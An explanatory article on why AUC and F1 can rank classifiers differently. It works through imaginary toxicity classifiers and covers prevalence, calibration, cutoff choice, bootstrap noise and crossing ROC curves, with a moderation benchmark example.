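# Why AUC and F1 can rank the same classifiers differently

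## What AUC and F1 measure

A binary classifier is a program that sorts items into two classes: spam and ordinary mail, scans with a tumour and scans without one, toxic comments and harmless ones. The class that the user wants to find is the positive class, and it is often much the rarer of the two. Most classifiers work in two steps. They first give each item a score, a number that is higher the more likely the item is to be positive by the model's estimate. They then flag every item whose score is at or above a cutoff. (Most of the literature says "threshold" instead of cutoff.)

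Researchers compare classifiers by running them on test items whose true class is known and summarizing the results in one or two numbers, among the most common of which are AUC and F1. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a classifier's scores rank positive items above negative ones, without using a particular cutoff. F1 measures how good the classifier's decisions are at one cutoff. Papers often report both. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), for instance, reports AUC along with F1 at a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Because the two numbers depend on different things, one model can have the higher AUC and another the higher F1 on the same test items, even when both are computed correctly.

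### One classifier and its four counts

An imaginary classifier, A, scores 1,000 comments for toxicity. Of these, 100 are toxic and 900 are not, so the prevalence (the share of items that are truly positive) is 10%. A assigns only four different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short enough to check by hand.

| Score | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 2 | 91% |
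| 0.3 | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 168 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 700 | 0.7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

With a cutoff of 0.5, A flags 22 comments, of which 20 are toxic (true positives, TP) and 2 are not (false positives, FP). It misses 80 toxic comments (false negatives, FN) and correctly leaves 898 harmless ones unflagged (true negatives, TN). These four counts make up the confusion matrix, and every measure of A's decisions is calculated from them. If the cutoff drops to 0.2, A also flags the 90 comments with a score of 0.3, and the counts become 80 TP, 32 FP, 20 FN and 868 TN, even though A and its scores haven't changed.

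The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flags, TP/(TP+FN). The false positive rate is the share of truly negative items that it flags, FP/(FP+TN). Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, TP/(TP+FP). Each rate uses counts from only one true class, while precision uses counts from both. A model's operating point is its pair of true and false positive rates at its cutoff.

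| Cutoff | TP | FP | FN | TN | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (flags nothing) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 80 | 898 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.909 | 91.8% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 32 | 20 | 868 | 0.80 | 0.036 | 0.714 | 94.8% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 200 | 5 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.222 | 0.322 | 79.5% |
| 0 (flags everything) | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 10.0% |

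The last column holds accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier sorts correctly. Accuracy is badly misleading here. A program that flags nothing gets 90.0%, because 900 of the 1,000 comments are harmless. With the cutoff at 0.05, A finds 95 of the 100 toxic comments, but its accuracy is only 79.5%. This happens because accuracy is an average of the success rates in the two classes, weighted by their size, so nine tenths of the weight falls on the harmless comments. The problem gets worse as positives become rarer. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed a test set with 1% positives, on which a rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives has an accuracy of only 0.949.

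### AUC as an area and as a count of pairs

Each row of the second table describes A at one cutoff. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve describes A at every cutoff by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves from high to low. A's curve starts at (0, 0), where A flags nothing, climbs steeply through (0.002, 0.20) and (0.036, 0.80), flattens out to (0.222, 0.95), and ends at (1, 1), where A flags everything. AUC is the area under this curve. With straight lines between the points, the area consists of four strips of 0.00022, 0.01667, 0.16333 and 0.75833, which total 0.939.

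AUC is easier to understand as a probability than as an area. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive item has a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this interpretation to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, building on earlier work in signal detection and statistics. To compute AUC from data, we give each possible pair of a positive and a negative item 1 point if the positive item has the higher score, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise, then average the points.

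A has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. A toxic comment with a score of 0.6 outscores the 898 harmless comments further down and ties with 2, so it earns 898 + 1 = 899 points. The rest goes the same way:

| Score of the toxic comments | How many | Harmless comments with a lower score | Harmless comments with the same score | Points for each | Points in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 898 | 2 | 899 | 17,980 |
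| 0.3 | 60 | 868 | 30 | 883 | 52,980 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 700 | 168 | 784 | 11,760 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0 | 700 | 350 | 1,750 |

The total is 84,470 points, and 84,470/90,000 = 0.939, the same as the area.

Hanley and McNeil counted pairs this way with real data. One reader had rated 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The pairs earned 2,642 points out of 2,958, or 0.893, which exactly equals the area under the curve drawn with straight lines. A smooth curve through the same ratings gave 0.911. They attributed the gap to the coarse scale, which produces many ties. Classifier A also has many ties, 7,860 of its 90,000 pairs, so finer scores might well raise or lower its AUC, depending on how those ties broke.

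*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, 2026) explains AUC values by comparing the scores of positives and negatives. If the two groups have identical score distributions, AUC is 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing. If every positive scores higher than every negative, AUC is 1. An AUC below 0.5 means that positives tend to score lower than negatives. Such a classifier can still be useful, because reversing its scores turns an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9.

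Because AUC is computed by counting pairs, it depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring A's scores or dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on prevalence. If the test set had eleven times as many harmless comments, spread over the four scores in the same proportions, both the points and the number of pairs would be eleven times as large, and AUC would stay the same. McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write AUC as one minus the average false positive rate, with the cutoff placed at the score of each positive item in turn. This formula has no term for how common positives are.

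### F1 at one cutoff

F1 comes from information retrieval, where a search engine has to find the few relevant documents in a large collection. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, that is, 2/(1/precision + 1/recall). Since 1/precision is (TP+FP)/TP and 1/recall is (TP+FN)/TP, this simplifies to a formula in counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

At a cutoff of 0.5, A has an F1 of 40/(40 + 2 + 80) = 0.328. At a cutoff of 0.2, it has an F1 of 160/(160 + 32 + 20) = 0.755. The same scores on the same comments can therefore give a poor F1 or a fairly good one, depending on the cutoff. No other cutoff gives A a higher F1 than 0.2 does, so 0.755 is A's best F1. Many comparisons use a default cutoff of 0.5 for every model instead of finding each model's best F1, and they don't include a check that 0.5 suits the model. The default is 0.5 mostly because a probability above one half means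 "more likely than not".

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the smaller of the two, so a high F1 requires both to be reasonably high. At a cutoff of 0.5, A has precision 0.909 and recall 0.20, while a program that flags everything has precision 0.10 and recall 1. The ordinary average is about 0.55 for both, but the harmonic mean is 0.328 for A and 0.182 for flagging everything.

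The 0.182 is worth remembering as a floor. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier gives every item the same score, and so knows nothing, the way to maximise its expected F1 is to flag everything. The floor moves with prevalence: it is 0.182 when 10% of items are positive and 0.667 when half of them are. An F1 of 0.6 would be far above what ignorance can achieve on A's comments, and slightly below it on a balanced test set. (Flagging nothing gives an F1 of 0 by the count formula, although precision is then 0/0.)

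The F1 formula does not include true negatives. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer held TP at 90, FN at 10 and FP at 10 while raising the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000, and F1 stayed at 0.900. This is sensible for a search engine, which should not get credit for the millions of irrelevant pages it did not return. True negatives are still indirectly related to F1, because in a test set of fixed size, each harmless comment that A stops flagging adds one true negative and removes one false positive, and having fewer false positives raises F1.

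The F1 formula also treats the classes unequally, so an F1 value is hard to interpret without knowing which class is positive. If "harmless" becomes the positive class for A at a cutoff of 0.2, the decisions don't change, but the 868 true negatives become true positives and F1 rises from 0.755 to 0.971. AUC stays at 0.939 after the same swap if the scores are also reversed.

### Where prevalence enters

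The count formula hides how F1 depends on prevalence. To bring it out, write π for prevalence, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate, and let the test set have n items. It contains πn positives and (1−π)n negatives, so that

TP = πtn

FN = π(1−t)n

FP = (1−π)fn

Put these into 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). The n cancels, and the terms 2πt and π(1−t) in the denominator add up to π(1+t), which leaves

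F1 = 2πt / (π(1+t) + (1−π)f)

For A at a cutoff of 0.2, the numerator is 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the denominator is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.0356 = 0.212, so F1 is again 0.755. Flagging everything makes t and f both 1, which gives the F1 floor of 2π/(1+π).

If A's operating point stays fixed and only the share of toxic comments changes, F1 is 0.872 when half the comments are toxic, 0.755 when 10% are, and 0.301 when 1% are. AUC is 0.939 in all three cases. The whole drop in F1 comes from the term (1−π)f. When positives are rare, even a small false positive rate applies to so many negatives that false positives outnumber true positives.

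Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, work through a case of this kind. They took 100 positives and 100 negatives, then added negatives with the same distribution of scores until 5% of the cases were positive. AUC was 0.934 both times. At an unchanged cutoff, precision fell from 94.4% to 47.2%, and F1 from 79.1% to 55.7%. Both examples simplify by holding the true and false positive rates, t and f, constant. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) considers the case where both rates fall along with prevalence, and concludes that F1 falls there too.

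So F1 values from test sets with different prevalence are not directly comparable. One way to correct for this is to recompute F1 from t and f at a single reference prevalence, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does with its "calibrated F1". The result still depends on the choice of cutoff, because t and f come from one operating point.

Prevalence affects how models compare on F1, even though it is the same for every model within one test set, because it sets the rate at which F1 trades missed positives against false alarms. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows that all operating points with the same F1 lie on a straight line in the ROC plot, and that the slope of that line depends on prevalence. For an F1 of 0.755 at 10% prevalence, the slope is about 5.5. A model whose false positive rate rises by one percentage point therefore has to find another 5.5% of the toxic comments to keep the same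 F1. On a balanced test set, it would need only 0.6%.

### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve shows precision over all cutoffs by plotting it against recall as the cutoff falls. The area under this curve is AUPRC, which papers also call PR-AUC or, for the usual step-by-step estimate, average precision. (AUC often goes by ROC-AUC or AUROC.) Average precision weights the precision at each cutoff by the recall gained there and adds up the results. For A, this is 0.20 × 0.909 + 0.60 × 0.714 + 0.15 × 0.322 + 0.05 × 0.100 = 0.664.

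That is much lower than 0.939, but the two scales have different baselines. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of roughly the prevalence, here 0.10. Like AUC, AUPRC doesn't require choosing a cutoff, but it uses precision and recall, as F1 does, and so depends on prevalence. In the two test sets of Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer with the same AUC of 0.934, average precision was 0.918 with balanced classes and 0.463 with 5% positives.

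### Calibration

A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies. About 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 should be positive, for example. Classifier A orders the comments well, but its scores are not calibrated. Of the 90 comments it scores at 0.3, 60 (67%) are toxic, and at 0.6 the share is 91%. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) separates three kinds of information in a classifier's output: the decisions it leads to under some rule, the size of the scores, and their order. F1 depends on the decisions and AUC on the order, so neither measures calibration.

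Poor calibration can still change F1, but it doesn't always. In an experiment with 5,000 cases, Baygin and colleagues converted calibrated probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p)), then either halved the log-odds, which moves the probabilities towards 0.5, or doubled them, which moves the probabilities away from it. The original and both altered versions had an AUC of 0.825. No case crossed 0.5, so accuracy at that cutoff stayed the same, and F1 could not have changed there either.

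A's scores are inaccurate in a way that moves some comments across the default cutoff of 0.5. Replacing each of its four scores with the share of comments at that score that are toxic (0.91, 0.67, 0.08 and 0.007) keeps the order the same, so AUC stays at 0.939. But the 90 comments that scored 0.3 now score above 0.5, which raises F1 at that cutoff from 0.328 to 0.755.

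## Finding why two classifiers change places

When one classifier has the higher AUC and another has the higher F1, a few checks in a fixed order will usually show why. The first is for noise, because a small test set can rank two equally good models in either order. The next steps are to compare the models' F1 at the original cutoff, then their F1 at each model's best cutoff, then their ROC curves. If the reversal disappears at the best cutoffs, a badly placed cutoff caused it. If it remains, the ROC curves cross. Prevalence also needs checking, because a change in the share of positives can reverse the models' F1 ranking even if their operating points stay the same.

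Two more imaginary classifiers, B and C, provide the examples. They score the same 1,000 comments as classifier A, 100 of them toxic.

| Classifier | Score | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 65 | 35 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | 115 |
| B | 0.1 | 25 | 750 |
| C | 0.7 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 0.3 | 45 | 140 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | 700 |

Counting pairs gives B 74,812.5 points out of 90,000 and C 79,900. With A included, the results are:

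| Classifier | AUC | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 | A cutoff that gives the best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.939 | 0.328 | 0.755 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.831 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.888 | 0.476 | 0.481 | 0.2 |

A and C both beat B on AUC and lose to it on F1 at a threshold of 0.5. On best F1, A beats B but C still loses. The two reversals have different causes, but they would look the same in a paper that reported only AUC and F1 at 0.5.

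### Ruling out noise

Another sample of 1,000 comments would give somewhat different values of AUC and F1. The bootstrap estimates how different, by imitating new samples with random draws from the existing one. A comparison of two classifiers calls for the paired version, which works like this for A and B:

1. Draw 1,000 comments at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some comments come up several times and others never.
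2. Compute F1 for A and for B on these same drawn comments, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form a 95% confidence interval for the true difference.

If the interval contains zero, the test set can't show which classifier has the higher F1. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* tests F1 differences this way. For AUC it uses the DeLong test, which needs no resampling because a formula estimates how the two AUCs vary together, using the positive and negative items that both classifiers scored. A reversal requires a difference in AUC and a difference in F1, so both have to pass their tests.

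Using the same draws for both classifiers matters because some comments are hard for any model. A draw that happens to contain many of them lowers both F1 values and leaves the difference almost unchanged. *MedSNIP* (2026), a study of medical fact-checking that uses 10,000 draws, notes that shared errors cancel within each draw, which tends to narrow the intervals. The gap between A's best F1 and B's, for example, is 0.105. By a standard large-sample approximation, its 95% interval would run from about 0.00 to 0.21 if the two models' errors were unrelated, and from about 0.03 to 0.18 if their F1 values had a correlation of 0.5 across draws. So 100 toxic comments are barely enough to distinguish an F1 of 0.755 from one of 0.650. The gap at the default cutoff, 0.322, is more than twice its margin of error even without using the same draws for both classifiers.

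F1 is unstable mainly because it depends on small counts. If a test set one tenth the size has 10 toxic comments, and A finds 8 of them while raising 3 false alarms, its F1 is 0.762. One more miss lowers it to 0.700. In the full test set, one more miss only lowers F1 from 0.755 to 0.749. Adding thousands of easy harmless comments to the small test set wouldn't make F1 more stable, because F1 doesn't use true negatives.

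False positives can be scarce too. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that a false positive rate of 0.001 on 10,000 negatives means only 10 false positives, so a few more or fewer change the rate a lot. They prove that at any prevalence, the error in precision is at most the larger of the relative errors in the true and false positive rates. In their example, both relative errors are 10%, so the error in precision is at most 0.1. If the relative error in the false positive rate grows to 50%, the limit rises to 0.5, which is too loose to be useful for most purposes.

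The bootstrap becomes unreliable when positives are few. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated classifiers at 10% prevalence and counted how often a 95% interval for F1 contained the true value. With 30 to 100 texts (about 3 to 10 positives), the ordinary bootstrap interval rarely contained it even 90% of the time. With 100 to 300 texts, it often still fell short of 95%. Adding one imaginary item to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before resampling almost always fixed the problem. Anglin tested intervals for a single F1, but an interval for the difference between two F1 values probably has the same weakness in small test sets.

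The draws also have to match how the data came about. Ten comments by one user aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, so drawing whole users is better. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which forecasts clinical assessments, draws from its 539 test patients, keeps all of a patient's days together, and reports the variation between training runs separately. Many papers report only the variation between training runs. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (Hafsati and Loughzali, 2026), which predicts when a listener in a meeting will say something like "mm-hm", explains that this isn't enough because repeated runs on a fixed set of meetings measure reproducibility, and another set of meetings could still give a different result.

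AUC usually varies less than F1. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of models that detect facial movements, split the same people into training and test groups in many ways and measured how much each metric changed. For six of the movements, F1 at a fixed cutoff varied more than twice as much as AUC, and for one of them nearly three times as much. AUC varied slightly more for only two movements. According to the paper, F1 gains of 0.01 or 0.02 may lie entirely within this variation. So when a model leads clearly on AUC and trails by a point or two on F1, noise in F1 is a likely explanation.

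### A badly placed cutoff

A loses to B at the default cutoff of 0.5 because that cutoff suits B's scores but not A's. At 0.5, B finds 65 toxic comments with 35 false alarms, while A finds only 20. At 0.2, A finds 80 with 32 false alarms, which is better than B's result at 0.5 on both counts.

This problem doesn't affect AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose we replace every score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function. AUC stays the same, but the classifier now flags a comment when g(s) is at least 0.5. For any cutoff c on the old scores, we can choose g so that exactly the scores of c or higher become 0.5 or higher. F1 at 0.5 then equals the F1 that the classifier had at c. Rescaling can therefore change F1 at 0.5 to any value the classifier had at some cutoff, but to no other value.

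Raising A's scores to different powers produces the whole range:

| Change to A's scores | 0.6 becomes | 0.3 becomes | 0.1 becomes | 0.02 becomes | AUC | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.939 | 0 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.939 | 0.328 |
| Square root | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.939 | 0.755 |
| Fourth root | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.939 | 0.481 |
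| Eighth root | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.939 | 0.182 |

Comparing the squared and square-root versions at a threshold of 0.5 would suggest that one classifier is useless and the other fairly good, although both contain the same information. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) likewise points out that two classifiers can have identical ROC and precision-recall curves and still differ in F1.

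Gaps of this size also occur with real models. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes an image model with an AUC of 0.940. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 values for the two classes) was 0.385 at a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.867 at a cutoff chosen on validation data. Another model in the paper, with an AUC of 0.786, flagged nobody at 0.5, and tuning the cutoff raised its macro F1 from 0.354 to 0.752. *MIRROR* (2026) reports a radiology model that looks for 14 findings. At 0.5 it never flagged 11 of them in 12,000 test studies, even though it ranked the studies usefully. Its AUC for one of those 11 was 0.830.

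Using the same cutoff for every model can bias a comparison because it lowers F1 more for some kinds of model than for others. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) measured how much F1 rose on 45 tasks when each model's cutoff was tuned instead of left at the default. The average gain was 0.044 for logistic regression, 0.057 for a form of gradient boosting and about 0.10 for random forests. The default cutoff therefore puts random forests at an average disadvantage of 0.05 to 0.06 against logistic regression, enough to reverse many close comparisons. The gains varied a lot between tasks, though. For logistic regression, their standard deviation was 0.087, twice their average, and on a credit-card fraud dataset the random forest gained nothing from tuning.

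Comparing the classifiers' best F1 scores is a quick way to test whether the default cutoff explains the reversal. It does if the order on best F1 agrees with the order on AUC, as it does for A and B. Best F1 slightly overstates a model's performance when the same items are used to choose the cutoff and to measure F1, so it is better to choose the cutoff on separate validation data for a final comparison.

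### ROC curves that cross

No cutoff gives C an F1 as high as the 0.650 that B reaches. C's possible F1 values are 0.476, 0.481 and, if it flags everything, 0.182. Yet C has the higher AUC, 0.888 against 0.831.

The ROC curves show how both can be true. B's curve is higher on the left, where false positive rates are low. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 0.148 and a true positive rate of about 0.735, after which C's curve is higher. C leads over a wide region, which adds a lot of area under its curve but is of little use for F1. A false positive rate of 0.148 means 133 false alarms among the 900 harmless comments. Even a model that caught all 100 toxic comments at that rate would have an F1 of only 200/(200 + 133) = 0.60, below B's 0.650.

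Only crossing curves can cause this kind of reversal. The proof is short if we first rewrite the formula for F1. As before, t is the true positive rate, f is the false positive rate and π is prevalence. Let k stand for π/(1−π), the number of positives per negative. Taking the reciprocal of F1 = 2πt / (π(1+t) + (1−π)f) then gives

1/F1 = 1/2 + (f + k)/(2kt)

Within one test set, k is the same for every model, so F1 rises with t/(f + k). This ratio is the slope of the line from (−k, 0), a little to the left of the ROC plot, to the operating point (f, t). A model's F1 is highest at the operating point with the steepest line. At 10% prevalence, k is 0.111, and the steepest lines for A, B and C have slopes of 5.5, 4.3 and 2.9.

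Now suppose that model X has an ROC curve that lies on or above model Y's everywhere.

1. Take the operating point (f, t) where Y has its best F1.
2. At the same false positive rate f, X's curve has a true positive rate of t or more. The line from (−k, 0) to that point on X's curve is therefore at least as steep.
3. That point might lie on a straight stretch of X's curve between two cutoffs. Along a straight stretch the slope of the line from (−k, 0) only rises, only falls or stays the same, so one end of the stretch has a line at least as steep as any point in between.
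4. Both ends are operating points that X really has. X's best F1 is therefore at least as high as Y's.

The argument works for any k, and so at every prevalence. A's curve lies above B's and on or above C's (A and C share the point where t is 0.95 and f is 0.222), so neither B nor C can have a higher best F1 than A.

C has the higher AUC and B has the higher best F1, so their curves must cross. By the same result, if C's curve were on or above B's everywhere, C's best F1 would be at least as high as B's. B's curve can't be on or above C's everywhere either, because B's AUC would then be at least as high as C's.

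One curve dominates another if it lies on or above it everywhere. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that on a given test set one model dominates another in the ROC plot exactly when it dominates in the precision-recall plot. This is because two models with the same true positive rate have the same number of true positives, so the one with fewer false positives has higher precision at the same recall. Sumpter (2023), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, notes that best F1 never ranks a dominated model above the one that dominates it, whereas the paper's proposed measure can do so for some irregular curves. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) calls dominance the only objective ranking of ROC curves and describes ranking by AUC as subjective. That description is fair for B and C because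 their curves cross, so either can be the better choice, depending on which false positive rates are acceptable.

Davis and Goadrich also constructed an extreme example in which two classifiers' ROC curves cross, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first classifier has the higher AUC, 0.875 against 0.813, but the second ranks over half of the positives near the top and has the larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.514 against 0.038.

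Two ROC curves can differ sharply at the left edge and still have nearly the same AUC. Sumpter trained logistic regression and gradient boosting to find tiny calcium deposits in mammograms, present in 2.3% of the image regions. Both models had an AUC of 0.92 on the test half, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to 0.038. Their best F1 values were 0.60 and 0.69. The leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot can contribute at most 0.01 to AUC. But a false positive rate of 0.01 means about 55 false alarms in this test set, which has only 130 positives, so small differences there have a large effect on F1. With so few positives, the F1 gap may be partly noise. A real difference is still likely, because the models also differed by 13 percentage points on Sumpter's own precision measure, with an interval from 6 to 21.

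An important crossing near the left edge of an ordinary ROC plot is almost invisible. A logarithmic scale for the false positive rate, which Brabec and colleagues use in one of their plots, spreads that region out. The ROC curves of two similar models also tend to cross several times by chance. Whether a crossing matters can be judged from best F1 and its bootstrap interval.

### A change in prevalence

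Crossing curves don't always produce a reversal. The curves of B and C cross at any prevalence, but on a balanced test set C would have a higher F1 as well as a higher AUC.

To see this, hold each model at the operating point that gives its best F1 on the original comments. B's has a true positive rate of 0.65 and a false positive rate of 0.039, and C's has rates of 0.95 and 0.222. B misses more toxic comments and C raises more false alarms. If only the mix of comments changes, F1 becomes:

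| Prevalence | F1 of B | F1 of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.236 | 0.079 |
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.481 |
| 26% | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| 50% | 0.770 | 0.875 |

AUC is 0.831 for B and 0.888 for C in every row. The ratio t/(f + k) explains the swap. When positives are rare, k is close to zero and the order depends mostly on t/f, which is 16.7 for B and 4.3 for C. When positives are common, k is large compared with f, so false positives matter less and the order depends mostly on t, where C leads. The tie comes where the two ratios are equal:

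0.65/(0.0389 + k) = 0.95/(0.2222 + k)

This gives k = 0.358, or a prevalence of 26%. Retuning the cutoff doesn't change the conclusion. At 50% prevalence, a cutoff of 0.4 raises B's F1 slightly to 0.783, still well below C's 0.875.

Two operating points can swap places in this way only if one has both the higher true positive rate and the higher false positive rate. At the default cutoff of 0.5, C's true positive rate of 0.50 and false positive rate of 0.067 are both worse than B's, so B has the higher F1 at every prevalence.

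In 2020 Brabec and colleagues showed two classifiers whose F1 ranking reversed as prevalence changed, and found the same for the area under the precision-recall curve. They warned that an author could pick the prevalence at which a favoured method wins. They proposed plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting it for one test set.

They also advised against discarding items from a test set until its prevalence matches that of real use. They used an image classifier to find pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard, in a standard validation set where 0.1% of pictures show one. They discarded random negatives until the prevalence was 1%, and did this 30 times. The precision-recall curves differed considerably, even though each came from 5,000 pictures. It is better to measure t and f on all the data and put the desired prevalence into the formula. This assumes that the new setting has the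 same kinds of positives and negatives in different proportions. If harmless comments in the new setting are harder to tell from toxic ones, the false positive rate will change too.

A change in prevalence can also turn a good cutoff into a bad one. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) computed the cutoff with the highest F1 as positives became rarer by several orders of magnitude. In one of its settings, the best cutoff rose from around 0.55 to around 0.99. C's best cutoff also rises as positives become rarer. At 10% prevalence, C gets its highest F1 by flagging scores of 0.3 and above, but when prevalence is below about 9.6%, it does so by flagging only scores of 0.7.

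If AUC and F1 are computed on the same test set, prevalence is the same for both models, so it can't by itself explain why the two metrics rank them differently. It may be the cause when a published F1 ranking changes on new data, or when F1 values come from different groups of items. Hafsati and Loughzali had two sets of test meetings in which the prevalence of backchannels ("mm-hm" and the like) differed by a factor of 1.5, so they compared F1 only within each set and used AUC for comparisons between the sets.

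### A moderation benchmark where F1 rose as AUC fell

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read a post and return a choice or a probability instead of written text. They ran each model once with the post alone and once with the five most similar posts, along with the label that each of those posts had in the dataset. The question was whether the added examples helped. In the runs below, the model returned a probability that the post was offensive or unsafe, and Mazzoni and Failla used a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Laya's results on three datasets were:

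| Dataset | Examples added | AUC | F1 | Accuracy | Share flagged | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | No | 0.604 | 57.3% | 56.1% | 60.8% | 59% |
| HateXplain | Yes | 0.515 | 59.3% | 43.3% | 97.4% | 59% |
| OLID | No | 0.800 | 62.0% | 74.5% | 34.3% | 50% |
| OLID | Yes | 0.702 | 56.1% | 52.9% | 74.3% | 50% |
| ModerationBench | No | 0.658 | 46.7% | 62.2% | 41% | 46% |
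| ModerationBench | Yes | 0.723 | 53.8% | 50.5% | 77% | 46% |

(The last column and the shares flagged on ModerationBench follow from the other figures in the benchmark.)

On HateXplain, the examples lowered AUC but raised F1 by two points. Noise is unlikely to explain either change. The 95% interval for the fall in AUC is 0.078 to 0.099, and a rough calculation that ignores the pairing puts the rise in F1 at about three standard errors on 14,123 posts.

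F1 rose because, with the examples, Laya flagged 97.4% of all posts. Recall went up from 70.1% to 98.4%, while precision dropped from 48.5% to 42.5%. Multiplying precision by the share flagged and dividing by recall gives the prevalence, about 42%. At that prevalence, flagging every post, which requires no information about the posts, gives an F1 of 59.2%. Laya's 59.3% is almost the same, and its earlier 57.3% was lower. Mazzoni and Failla report F1 only at a cutoff of 0.5, so the best F1 of each version is unknown. But lowering the cutoff to 0 would have given Laya 59.2% without any examples, which accounts for nearly all of the two-point gain. The examples moved scores above the fixed cutoff and made their ranking worse. Mazzoni and Failla similarly connect the higher F1 with the larger number of positive predictions.

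The examples raised F1 despite lowering AUC partly because offensive posts were common in this dataset. If both versions kept their operating points on a dataset with fewer offensive posts, they would tie on F1 at a prevalence of roughly 34%, and below that the version without examples would be ahead. On OLID, where about 33% of the posts are offensive, the examples also made Laya flag far more posts, but they lowered both AUC and F1, so both metrics ranked the version without examples higher.

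On ModerationBench, the conflict was between AUC and accuracy. The examples raised Laya's AUC, with an interval for the gain of 0.046 to 0.084, and raised F1 by seven points, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.5%. Recall on unsafe posts increased from 55.2% to 96.3%, while the false positive rate roughly doubled, from about 35% to 69%. Because 70% of the posts were safe, the added false positives outnumbered the additional unsafe posts caught. Flagging nothing would have given 70% accuracy. The ranking had improved, but a cutoff of 0.5 was too low for the new scores. When Mazzoni and Failla had Laya choose between the labels "safe" and "unsafe" on the same posts, the examples raised AUC from 0.521 to 0.661 and accuracy from 46.5% to 66.0%.

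## Checking where a 0.5 cutoff falls for each model

Although 0.5 is too high a cutoff for A's scores, it is the best possible cutoff when scores are calibrated, a false alarm is as bad as a miss, and the aim is high accuracy or low expected loss. Several common ways of building a classifier produce uncalibrated scores, and a few simple checks usually detect this.

### When 0.5 is the right cutoff

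Let p be the true probability that an item is positive. Suppose a false alarm costs c(FP), a miss costs c(FN) and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item then has an expected cost of (1−p) × c(FP), and leaving it has an expected cost of p × c(FN). Flagging is at least as cheap when

p ≥ c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN))

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. If both errors cost the same, the right-hand side is 0.5. This cutoff also gives the highest expected accuracy, because accuracy counts every error equally. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5 and usually well below it.

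Unequal costs can move the best cutoff far from 0.5. In Elkan's example, a card company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment of x dollars earns 2% of x, and approving a fraudulent one loses x. To maximize its expected gain, the company should refuse a payment when the probability of fraud is at least (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). This cutoff is 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 3.8% for $1,000. It approaches 0.5 only as the payment approaches zero.

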